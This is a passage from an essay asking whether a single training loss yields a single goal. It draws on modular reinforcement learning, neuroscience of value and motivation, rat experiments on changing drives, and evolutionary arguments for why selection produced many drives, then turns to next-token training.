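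The separate learners did far better than one learner trained on everything. A single Q-learner averaged 6.285 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with a strict order of priorities could reach 8.612. W-learning scored 13.446 with tables of about 1,600 values. A controller that learned from the overall score which learner to follow scored 13.641, but it needed 9.6 million values. The crude rule of bidding expected gains did best, at 15.313. Humphrys attributes this to how rarely the house produced conflicts like the one in his example, since two learners that favored roughly the same direction tended to have similar expected gains.

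The comparison slightly favored W-learning and the bidding rule. For both, Humphrys used an evolutionary search, guided by the overall score, to set the size of each learner's rewards. He did not do this for the single Q-learner. But he described what the successful robots learned as a "purely reactive strategy", so they too had many needs, one body and no planner.

Internal conflict need not be a defect that evolution failed to remove. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible structure can contain agents in conflict with one another even though the whole has a single purpose. They conclude that conflict can arise when natural selection acts only on the collective. Their result shows that this is possible but does not trace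 any actual human conflict to this cause. Still, a mind that wavers between two courses of action need not have started with two purposes, so inner conflict is a poor guide to a mind's origins.

### Whether the brain has a common currency

One reason Dulberg and colleagues give for trying a modular design is that the brain may not use a *common currency*, a single scale for comparing the value of different goods. But their own agents do use one. They add the food network's estimate to the water network's, which makes sense only if a unit of one is worth a unit of the other. Humphrys's robot likewise compares weights from different learners. Even when rewards are kept separate, the needs must still be traded off against each other later.

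Economists have long held that people choose *as if* they had placed all their options on one scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, argued that a few brain areas appear to contain such a scale. Their meta-analysis of imaging studies pointed mainly to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Activity there rises with the value of many kinds of goods, from money and food to attractive faces, and predicts the rates at which people will trade one for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a single scale but treats as well established that activity in specific regions reflects the size of a reward.

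Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that some neurons respond more strongly to better options. They deny that this reveals a common currency, by which they mean a number that each option has regardless of the alternatives. In the original study of such neurons, by Tremblay and Schultz, the neurons responded weakly to an option when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to say that the neurons represent a preference than that they adjust their range to the options on offer. If they represent a preference, the options have been compared before these neurons respond.

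They also argue that people often don't need to work out values. A very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without assigning a value to either. Someone looking for a flat may compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are similar. Rules like this can even produce stable circular preferences, which no assignment of values to the options can reproduce.

Their alternative is that the brain learns directly which action to take. They describe a learner whose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It may end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights produce the best possible behaviour but don't record that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

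An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv cite, suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, presumably because it had been the better one in its pair. If they had learned the value of each option, they would have tended to choose the rewarding one.

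Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that direct learning still depends on a common currency. A direct learner strengthens an action when the total reward that follows is high and weakens it when the total is low. Computing that total requires putting food, safety and whatever else the agent cares about on one scale. The agent may not consult this scale when it chooses, but it needed the scale to learn what to do. Hayden and Niv partly concede this, saying that adding up future rewards of different kinds presupposes some common scale of reward.

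Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the brain combines its needs. Sripada's reply fits Byrnes's picture of a single reward and is compatible with Hayden and Niv's view that many choices involve no comparison of values. The imaging results alone cannot settle the matter, because anything that influences choice, including attention, will tend to vary with value. Hayden and Niv propose a sharper test, which to their knowledge nobody had tried. If neurons encode value, they should respond to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together much as they respond to one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the animal has never seen the combination.

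Whether drives share a common currency matters less to the argument about planners than one might expect. A common currency would let a planner compare a route to food with a route to water, but it would not produce the routes. The maze animal with cached values could use it just as well.

### Pursuing two goals at once

All the agents so far end up doing one thing at a time. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of compositional control*, studied a task in which people could compromise between two targets. Fifty healthy volunteers and 19 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains used a joystick to chase fleeing prey on a screen. The prey differed in speed and in how many points they were worth. When two were in view, a player could chase either one or steer a course that kept both within reach.

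Chericoni and colleagues modelled each player as having one controller for each prey, which steers towards it, and a process that sets how much each controller contributes. The weight runs from 0, for full pursuit of the less valuable prey, to 1, for full pursuit of the more valuable one. Players spent 36 to 43 per cent of the time at weights between 0.15 and 0.85, which the researchers counted as a blend. This model explained the players' movements better than one in which only one controller acted at a time.

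In the patients, the activity of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, predicted large changes in the blend. The activity of neurons in the hippocampus, a region better known for memory and navigation, tracked the current blend. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the region at the centre of Hayden and Niv's critique, was consistent with a record of the prey's current value. Hayden is also a senior author on this study, which does not treat that activity as the process that switches between goals.

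Blending would let an animal in open country avoid committing early to one goal, although it would not help at a junction in a maze. It also lets a few controllers cover many combinations of goals. The controllers that fitted best reacted to the prey's current position and velocity, which requires no search through possible plans. But the same model often fitted simulated players who also anticipated where the prey would be, so the result doesn't show how far ahead people were looking. Catching either prey also earned players points, which gave them a common scale from the start, whereas a hungry and thirsty animal has to get a common scale some other way or manage without one.

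## What makes a planner neutral between goals, and whether animals have one

The third premise is that the machinery the drives share includes a planner that takes the current goal as input. Conflict between drives is weak evidence for this, since the agents that Dulberg and colleagues built settled such conflicts by adding four numbers. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change an animal's needs and observe what it does next. Interpreting these experiments requires a clearer definition of a goal-neutral planner and of which parts can be neutral.

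### Goal in, plan out

General-purpose search, as johnswentworth uses the term, is close to a goal-neutral planner, but the definition specifies only that it takes a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. The range should include a wide variety of realistic problems but need not include every possible one, since that would be computationally hopeless.

The definition doesn't specify what happens in between. johnswentworth thinks people seldom plan by making up complete plans and discarding the bad ones, though many people picture planning that way. For example, someone with a full diary who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, because time is their scarcest resource. Next they pick a shop near wherever they will be at that hour. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, so they move the trip to the end of the day, and only then do they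 have a complete plan.

In a comment under johnswentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objects that the definition seems too broad. The standard calculation for fitting a line to data returns the best line for any set of points, yet he would not call it a search, because it doesn't generate and compare options. A stored list of ready-made plans, one for each of a million goals, would also meet the definition. Requiring the planner to use the same mechanism for every goal excludes the list, though a fixed calculation could still qualify. This hardly matters for retargeting, since an engineer only needs a place to insert the goal.

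A-star search, a standard method of finding routes, is a good example because its parts are easy to separate. It keeps a list of the places it has reached on a map and gives each a score f, which is the distance travelled so far, g, plus an estimate of the distance still to go, h:

f = g + h

It then explores onward from the place with the lowest score. Suppose the maze animal wants to reach the nest. One junction is 3 steps from the start and 6 from the nest in a straight line, for a score of 9. Another is 5 steps from the start and 2 from the nest, for a score of 7, so the search continues from there. If that corridor is a dead end, the search goes back to the first junction. Because a straight line is never longer than the real route, the method always finds a shortest route if there is one.

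The planner here has a world model (the map), a search procedure (the rule about which place to explore from) and a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that guides the search (the straight-line estimate). Any of them can favour some goals over others. If an animal noticed only water as it explored, its map would be no use for finding the nest. A procedure that always worked backwards from the trough could find only routes to water. A heuristic such as "head for the damp air" would speed up the search for water but misdirect the search for warmth.

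Straight-line distance, by contrast, helps with any destination. johnswentworth argues that many heuristics are like this because they depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Looking for a free hour first helps the person with the full diary plan a workout or a holiday as much as a shopping trip, but it would be little help to someone with endless spare time. One general way to produce heuristics is to ignore most of the constraints on a problem, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide. The straight-line estimate comes from ignoring the walls of the maze.

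Even A-star search is neutral only between places on a map. It can't plan to "be warm by noon without meeting the dog" unless the map includes temperatures, times and the dog's habits. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and one part of a planner may be more neutral than another.

### Changing the goal

The test for a goal-neutral planner is to change the goal without retraining the system and see whether its behaviour changes appropriately at once.

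A thermostat passes a loose version of this test, because the heating comes on immediately when someone turns the dial from 18 degrees to 21. But its only possible goals are temperatures, and it can pursue them only by switching the heating on or off. So the test has to cover a wide range of goals, including goals that need more than one step.

An animal that relies on cached values can also pass the test if the goal is familiar. The maze animal that relied on them could switch from food to water as soon as it became thirsty, and it failed only when it had a new need for warmth. Experimenters therefore need a goal the animal has never pursued, or a bodily state it has never been in.

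The *successor representation* is a halfway case. It stores, for each turn, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place afterwards if it goes on behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. To value a turn, the animal multiplies these expected visits by what each place is worth to it now and adds up the results:

value of a turn = Σ (expected visits to place p) × (current worth of p)

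Because the two parts are separate, the animal can change what a place is worth and get new values for every turn without further learning. The weakness is that the stored expectations assume it will behave as usual. Suppose the eastern corridor leads to a second junction, with water one way and the nest the other, and on past trips east the animal has gone to the water nine times out of ten. The western corridor passes a patch of sunlight. Now the animal is cold, the nest is worth 10, the sunlight is worth 2 and nothing else matters. Ignoring the discount for delay, the animal values going west at 2 and going east at 0.1 × 10 = 1, because it expects to turn towards the water as it usually does. It goes west, even though it would have chosen the nest if it had started at the second junction. A planner would have valued going east at 10, because it would have counted on turning towards the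 nest.

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes both the goal and the situation as input. A designer might train one on hundreds of destinations in the maze. It might then reach a new destination without searching through routes, because the destination resembles those it was trained on. Whether it counts as a goal-neutral planner depends on how far beyond its training goals it still works. The test can measure that, but it can't show from behaviour alone whether the system is searching.

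Failure can also be ambiguous, because an animal may have a planner and not use it. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why a brain might use both planning and cached values. Planning makes good use of limited experience, but the number of possible futures grows quickly. Ten junctions with two turns each give 1,024 routes. Cached values take longer to learn but can be used immediately. A brain that relied on whichever method was less uncertain might plan at first and switch to cached values with practice. Consistent with this, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Steven Byrnes, 2024) mentions a 1982 study by Adams in which rats that had practised an action for long enough kept doing it after its outcome had lost its value.

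An animal can also fail because its new need never becomes a goal. It may know which lever produces sugar-water and be able to act on that knowledge, but not know that sugar-water would help with thirst. So experiments can test an animal's map of what its actions produce, its planner, and the link from drive to goal.

### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known experiment on cognitive maps in 1930. They ran hungry rats through a maze daily and counted how often the rats entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end from the first day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. 1cademy's *Tolman's Latent Learning Experiment*, which repeats a textbook account, reports that once the third group had found food, they got through the maze as quickly as the rats that had been fed from the start.

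The rats had evidently learned something about the layout before there was any food reward, and Tolman concluded that they had a mental map. This is good evidence that the knowledge is not tied to one reward, but weaker evidence of a planner. A successor representation could explain much of the result, since a rat that has wandered through the maze will have stored which turns tend to bring it near the end, and can use this as soon as there is food there. The experiment also didn't change any drive. The rats were hungry throughout, and on the eleventh day they learned where the food was.

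### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used salt to change the drive itself. Laboratory rats normally get enough salt from their food, so a strong need for it is new to them.

The experiment had 12 rats and three metal levers, which came out of the walls of the chamber at different times. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water three times as salty as sea water into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat received sugar solution. Neither liquid followed the third. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

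After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it at once and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the third lever. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, though they had not tasted the very salty solution again.

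Cached values cannot explain this, because every past experience of the lever had been bad. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the state of the body modifies what the animal has learned:

value of a cue = (r + log κ) + γ × (value of what follows)

Here r is the learned value and γ is the discount factor. The factor κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned, so log κ is 0, and it rises with the need for salt. If r is −3 and nothing follows, the lever is worth −3 when log κ is 0 and +2 when log κ reaches 5. Multiplying −3 by a positive factor could not have made the lever attractive, because the result would still be negative. But if κ raised the value of every cue, the third lever would have become attractive too, so the rats must have remembered which lever went with saltiness. Robinson and Berridge agree that the change depended on this memory of the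 taste.

The idea that a need changes how strongly a cue attracts an animal predates the salt lever experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that food and its cues attract an animal strongly when it is hungry and much less when it is full. The experiment showed that a cue can also change from disgusting to desired when the animals are in a state they had apparently never been in.

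Byrnes suspects that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt before, and had noticed that slightly salty food was good at those times. They might then have generalised to very salty water. He does not think this is the most likely explanation, but it would make the result less surprising.

The experiment is a limited test of planning. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. Approaching it did not help the rats, just as running away from it in training had not protected them from the squirt. The result is strong evidence that a new need can change what an animal wants without new learning, but it is little evidence about whether the animal can work out how to get what it wants.

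### Needs that do not reach the plan

The same need for salt has a different effect when a rat has to take an action and walk a short way to get salt. Byrnes describes a simplified version of a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, in which a cage had two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. The experimenters then made all the rats short of salt, closed the doors and disconnected the lever.

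The two groups pressed the lever equally, whereas a planner with salt as its goal would have made the first group press much more than the second. Yet the amount of pressing did depend on the rats' need for salt, and on how often they had tasted salt water in the cage. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself reminded the rats of salt and made them generally eager to do something, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. If he is right, someone who watched only the first group would have mistaken this eagerness for a plan.

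Byrnes summarises another experiment, by Dickinson and Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry. The rats did not favour the lever, even though sugar-water would have relieved their thirst and dry pellets would not.

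Another group of rats had tasted both foods while thirsty before they ever saw the lever or the chain. Like the others, they learned the two actions while hungry. When they were thirsty again, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, even though they had never used the lever to get sugar-water while thirsty. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings sugar-water, and that sugar-water is good when one is thirsty. This is the best evidence for a planner in any of these experiments, though the plan involved only pressing a lever and walking to the drink. It also suggests that the first group had a working map and planner but lacked a link from thirst to sugar-water.

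In 1992, Balleine found both kinds of behaviour in the same animals. According to a later review that Byrnes quotes, rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry still pressed it often when full, unless they had tried the food while full. But they did not then open the flap in front of the food. Rats that had learned when they were not hungry pressed slowly after missing meals, but often opened the flap. The change in hunger immediately affected whether the rats opened the flap, but barely affected how much they pressed the lever.

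The flap may simply have smelled of food. In a 1995 follow-up, though, the experimenters tested the effect of distance more carefully. They found that trying the food in the new state had only a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results, and a larger effect on actions further from the food. The familiarity of the food also matters. When other researchers used weaker sugar-water, thirsty rats favoured the lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and thought it was because weak sugar-water tasted similar enough to plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

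This also happens to people. Dickinson ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. His planning had worked, but it was aimed at a food he had already developed an aversion to.

### Innate drives and a shared learner

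Byrnes explains these results by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum. It has little useful content at birth, but it learns a world model and makes plans. All the drives rely on this one learner, so if Byrnes is right, the third premise is at least partly true.

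Evolution could build a circuit for "if short of salt, salt is good" into the steering subsystem, but it could not build in anything about metal levers, since no gene can specify where a particular rat's brain will store its idea of one. Byrnes's solution is a large set of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal of the steering subsystem from whatever the animal is thinking about. After training, the sight of the salt lever triggers a prediction of salt. The steering subsystem then needs no concept of a lever, because it only has to combine "salt is coming" with "the body is short of salt" and respond positively.

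One especially important predictor learns how much overall approval a thought will receive, which Byrnes calls its valence. Byrnes proposes that predictions of valence extend a long way back from an outcome, while most specific predictions, such as that of salt, fade within seconds or after a few intervening steps. In Robinson and Berridge's chamber, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt water arrived as it withdrew, so the prediction of salt was active while the rats were looking at the lever. A rat deciding whether to press a lever still has to press it, walk to the drink and open a flap. When the drink is still that many steps away, only the learned valence is strong enough to influence the decision, and the rat has to experience the drink in its new state before that valence can change.

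The proposal fits the results with the flap, the doors and the watermelon, but Byrnes already knew of these results when he developed it and did not use it to predict them. In a January 2026 update, he concedes that it is too simple for people. After gagging, Dickinson would have found even the distant thought of watermelon sickening, so some bodily predictions must extend further than the proposal implies.

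Some anatomical evidence supports a division of this general kind. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) examine recent cell atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum, which learn, have the most neurons, but these are largely the same few types repeated many times. The greatest variety of neuron types is in deeper regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko think this pattern is to be expected if learning needs a large general-purpose machine, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuitry. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in the deeper regions made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous.

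However, the variety of cell types is indirect evidence. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. A region that ran many such reflexes would need many cell types whether or not it also supplied goals to a shared planner. The steering subsystem is also not entirely fixed, since puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the relative strength of drives. Chen and Macosko compare this to changing the values in a program without rewriting its rules, which keeps the distinction but makes it less sharp.

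An essay in the magazine Asterisk that is sympathetic to Byrnes says that the details of his theory are far from validated and that testing it properly could take very large brain-mapping projects. The essay also cites work on fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. It takes this as a sign that brains train many separate predictors. The finding may also mean that "one shared learner" is too simple a description, because parts that learn from different signals need not share everything they learn.

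### A shared planner is not an impartial one

Even if all human drives use one planner, it doesn't follow that the planner will take any goal. A household might share one car that only goes to the shops and the school.

People can plan for a wide range of goals. Benito managed to ship books by Christmas, although no drive is specifically about doing that. A locksmith who doesn't want anything stolen can still work out how a burglar would get into a house. In Byrnes's theory, this is possible because almost any thought can acquire valence through learning. Wanting to do the job well, or enjoying the puzzle, is enough to keep the locksmith's search going.

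But the same theory makes valence part of the search. When a person thinks of a possible step, the brain evaluates the thought, and if the evaluation is bad enough, another thought replaces it. Someone planning a wedding may dread calling a difficult uncle who owns the ideal venue. Plans that begin with that call feel unpleasant as soon as they come to mind, so the planner may drop them before considering the venue. A-star search would have added a penalty for the call and kept the route on its list as long as the total was low. The person's map is neutral enough, since they know about the uncle and the venue, but their dislikes influence where they search.

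The bias can also work in the other direction. The salt-deprived rats pressed a lever whether or not it had ever opened the door to salt, so they seem to have favoured whatever plan was at hand. A hungry person may likewise think only of errands that go past the bakery.

The third premise is therefore most plausible in a weak form. Rats, and more clearly people, have knowledge that serves many drives and some ability to combine it for a new purpose. The experiments don't establish that any animal has a planner as neutral between goals as A-star search, and Byrnes's theory gives a reason to doubt that people do. If someone could replace one of a person's desires with another, that person would keep their knowledge, but different plans would occur to them, both because they would have a new goal and because different thoughts would feel worth pursuing.

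## Why selection for reproduction alone produced many drives

The fourth premise is that a network trained on one loss has one unchanging goal, whereas people have many drives. But this compares the criterion that shaped the network with the motives people ended up with. For a fair comparison, we need the human counterpart of the training loss.

The two candidates are *fitness*, success in leaving descendants, which is the criterion by which natural selection retains traits, and the reward that a brain produces and learns from within one lifetime. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat evolution and learning as two searches, one inside the other. Evolution tries out reward functions over generations. These are the rules that determine what an animal finds rewarding. Each animal then searches during its lifetime for ways to get reward where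 it lives.

If the human counterpart of the training loss is fitness, then humans also come from a process with a single criterion, and that process produced hunger, thirst and curiosity. If the counterpart is lifetime reward, a person and a reward-trained program may both learn from one number, since a fixed formula can combine many needs. The difference is then in the formula, which might include food, warmth and company for a person but only points in a game for a program. In either case, the difference between humans and programs is not simply that humans have many drives and programs have one loss.

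### Which comparison is better

| | What it changes | Does the acting system receive it? | How often it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | which genomes persist | no | a few offspring per lifetime |
| Lifetime reward | connections in one brain | yes | many times a day |
| Next-token loss | a network's weights | not normally | at every token |

The best argument for comparing fitness to a training loss is that an animal can't sense how many descendants it will have, just as a network doesn't normally receive its loss as input. Both criteria shape a system from outside and leave open what it will pursue. Evolution may also have supplied more than a reward function. Some researchers use the term "evolutionary pretraining" to mean that the cortex resembles a network that can already do useful things before it learns anything from experience. If so, selection did part of what training does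 in a network.

Steven Byrnes describes this view in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* and rejects it. In his account of the brain as a learning subsystem steered by innate drives, training corresponds to lifetime learning, and the drives are its reward function. Programmers who built an AI system on the same principles would write the reward function themselves, taking the role that evolution played for the brain, and the system's training would correspond to a childhood. Byrnes adds that such a system needs a reward function. MuZero, a program that learns by reinforcement, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

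He does not extend the comparison to language models. He thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating text, and that this process has no counterpart in biology, even in the way people copy one another. If he is right, both comparisons are poor guides to next-token training. The comparison with fitness is still more useful for testing premise 4, because the premise is about how an outside criterion relates to the goals of the system it shapes. Fitness is such a criterion, and selection for it produced the drives.

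### Why offspring are a poor guide to action

If selection retains whatever leaves more descendants, it is puzzling that people want anything besides descendants. The economist Arthur Robson argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) that an individual could not learn by observation how many offspring each choice produces, because a few offspring are too small a sample.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. For option B the probabilities are reversed. An individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It chooses A with probability

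(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (2/9 + 2/9) = 2/3

so it makes the wrong choice one time in three. An individual born with a preference for A never does. Counting only the offspring that follow the final choice, the born preference yields 5/3 on average and the experimenting 14/9. That is a difference of about 7 per cent per generation, enough to make one type four times as common as the other after twenty generations if they start out equal.

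Offspring also arrive too late for an animal to learn from them. The essay in Asterisk points out that an animal that had to learn from survival or reproduction would be dead, or would have failed to mate, before the lesson could help. A liking for certain foods gives it a signal at every meal, and that signal reflects how eating those foods turned out for many ancestors. Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board because it could not calculate to the end of the game. Pieces matter in chess only as a means to winning, but counting them helps a player who can't see that far ahead.

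Selection could in principle fix the animal's actions as well as its likings. Robson argues that it often does not because animals face new situations. Food has been good for animals for millions of years, but no genome could record which valley has food this spring. He compares nature to an employer who cannot be on the spot, so sets the employee's incentives and leaves the decisions to them. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) analyses an individual that chooses repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. If the individual values outcomes by the rate at which they can be expected to produce offspring, it can adapt to any odds with a simple rule of thumb. Conversely, any rule that works as well whatever the odds must lead the individual to choose as if it valued outcomes this way.

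This explains why individuals value something other than offspring, but not which things or how strongly. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, derive an answer from the mistakes that individuals make. Suppose an animal must decide whether to eat, and count surviving long enough to reproduce as a success worth 1. Let δ be the animal's estimate of how much eating will change its chance of success, and Δ the true change. An animal that valued only success would eat whenever δ was above zero. If it also gets a value y from eating itself, it eats whenever δ + y is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y is the one for which

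average of Δ, over all cases in which δ = −y, is 0

In other words, the animal should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the animal estimates that eating will change its chances of success by δ, the true change averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If it estimates a loss of 0.1, eating raises its chances by 0.05 on average, so an animal that cared only about success would wrongly refuse. With y = 0.2, it eats whenever its estimate is above −0.2, the point at which the true average benefit is zero. If its estimates were less informative, so that the true change averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, and it would eat unless it was certain that eating would be fatal and refusing would be safe. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this extreme with blinking, which we can put off for only a few seconds.

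So how strongly an animal likes something need not match how important that thing is. Anyone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. On this account, an animal has several drives because it misjudges several kinds of action, and an animal that fully understood the world would do best to value only descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution cannot easily provide that understanding. A mutation can make carrots taste slightly better, but building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take trial and error among far more possibilities.

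Rayo and Robson add in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012, preliminary draft) that the best utility function can make an individual act against its own estimate of its fitness. They cite evidence that people with compatible immune systems smell good to each other, although nobody is born knowing about immune systems. In their model, the individual values offspring plus a correction that reflects what its ancestors' history has established. It will give up some expected offspring for more food, which lowers its fitness by its own estimate, but the correction makes its choices the best possible given both its own information and that history.

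These arguments infer what selection would favour from certain assumptions, not from observations of selection. The philosopher Jack Vromen objects to one of the assumptions. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, he argues that Robson overlooks other evolutionary ideas that lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour, such as the idea that minds consist largely of specialised mechanisms and quick rules of thumb. An animal with such a mind might not need a general scale of value, but it would still need something to make it eat long before it had offspring.

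### A search for food that produced thirst and curiosity

Simulations can test part of the argument, because the experimenter chooses what counts as fitness and can try thousands of reward functions. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) used a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned cached values by Q-learning. Its fitness rose by one each time it ate. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

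The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that each assigned a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They averaged each function's results over many agents, with the food and water in different corners. The best function gave −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. Every function that did better than the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents drank often and ate too little.

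So the search found a drive for water, although its only criterion was food. If the agent had lived longer, it might not have needed this drive. In their paper with Jonathan Sorg, Singh and colleagues note that an agent with enough time, a stable world and a suitable learning method could learn the best behaviour from a reward for fitness alone.

The foraging experiment in that paper is harder to explain by a short life. The grid had nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only from the same square. It learned a world model and used it to plan afresh at every step, but the model used only what the agent could sense at that moment, not where it had already looked. The model therefore kept predicting food where the agent had eaten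 before.

Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The reward functions in the search had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5b, and one it last took a hundred steps ago earns 0.99b, so the second part rewards actions the agent has not taken recently. The researchers searched over the relative sizes of a and b and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

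| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it usually got stuck acting on a false prediction. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of food. Planning did not remove the need for a novelty drive, because the plans relied on a faulty model. A better memory might have removed it, which fits Samuelson and Swinkels's claim that drives make up for what an individual doesn't understand.

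Both experiments have a limit that matters for premise 4, because the designers built a place for reward into every agent and used the search to choose what to put there. The results show that the best reward can differ from the criterion used in the search, but they don't show that a learner without such a place would develop one.

### From genomes to weights

Natural selection acts on a genome, which builds an animal that learns. What the animal learns during its life does not change the genome, so selection can influence that learning only in advance, for instance by changing what the animal likes. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, acts directly on the weights that produce the behaviour. If the maze animal tends to take the wrong turn, selection might give its descendants a liking for damp air, whereas training can correct the same mistake in the mechanical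 animal directly.

The other reasons for drives are also weaker in next-token training. An animal's offspring are few and come late, but a page of text contains hundreds of tokens, and the network's prediction of each one contributes to the loss immediately. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument relies on mutation having difficulty building knowledge into a brain, whereas much of what next-token training does is build knowledge into weights. Developers also commonly keep the weights fixed after training, so an inner reward would then have no further learning in the weights to guide.

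Gradient descent may not need to produce a goal. Rayo and Robson consider an automaton for which nature has specified the best action in every situation, leaving it nothing to work out for itself. They speculate that animals did not evolve this way because the list of actions would be immense. Training on billions of examples can come much closer to such a list than mutation can, though a network also has to handle situations outside its examples.

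Later training on reward is more like evolution, since a network may receive only one reward at the end of a long task. A network that has to find things out during the task might get more reward if it had a lasting tendency to explore, as the worm-eating agent did. But gradient descent could strengthen that tendency directly, as a habit, without creating either a drive that varies with need or a represented goal of finding new things.

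Having only one loss is therefore not enough to establish premise 4. Selection for descendants alone produced creatures that want food, company and answers to questions, so a single selection criterion does not guarantee a single goal. But the human case also does not show that gradient descent will create several drives, because most of the conditions that made drives useful to our ancestors are absent or weaker when a network learns to predict text.

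## What next-token training and later reward put into a network

A language model learns first from text that many people wrote for many purposes, and later from scores its developers give to its answers. Premise 4, that a network trained on one loss has one unchanging goal, is therefore partly a claim about how these two kinds of training change the weights. It is also a claim about behaviour. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models choose consistently and whether they can keep more than one quantity in balance.

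### One loss and many people's goals

The next-token loss is the average, over every token in a body of text, of

−log p(next token | preceding text)

Here p is the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss on a token is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

In one story, a traveller who has crossed a desert without water reaches a village and goes straight to the well. A network that gave the token "well" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 at that token, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. In another story, a traveller who has not eaten for two days reaches the same village and goes straight to the bakery. The same formula now gives a lower loss to a network that expected "bakery". Here is how three networks might do on the two stories.

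| What the network expects | p("well") in the thirsty story | p("bakery") in the hungry story | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either place, whatever the traveller needs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
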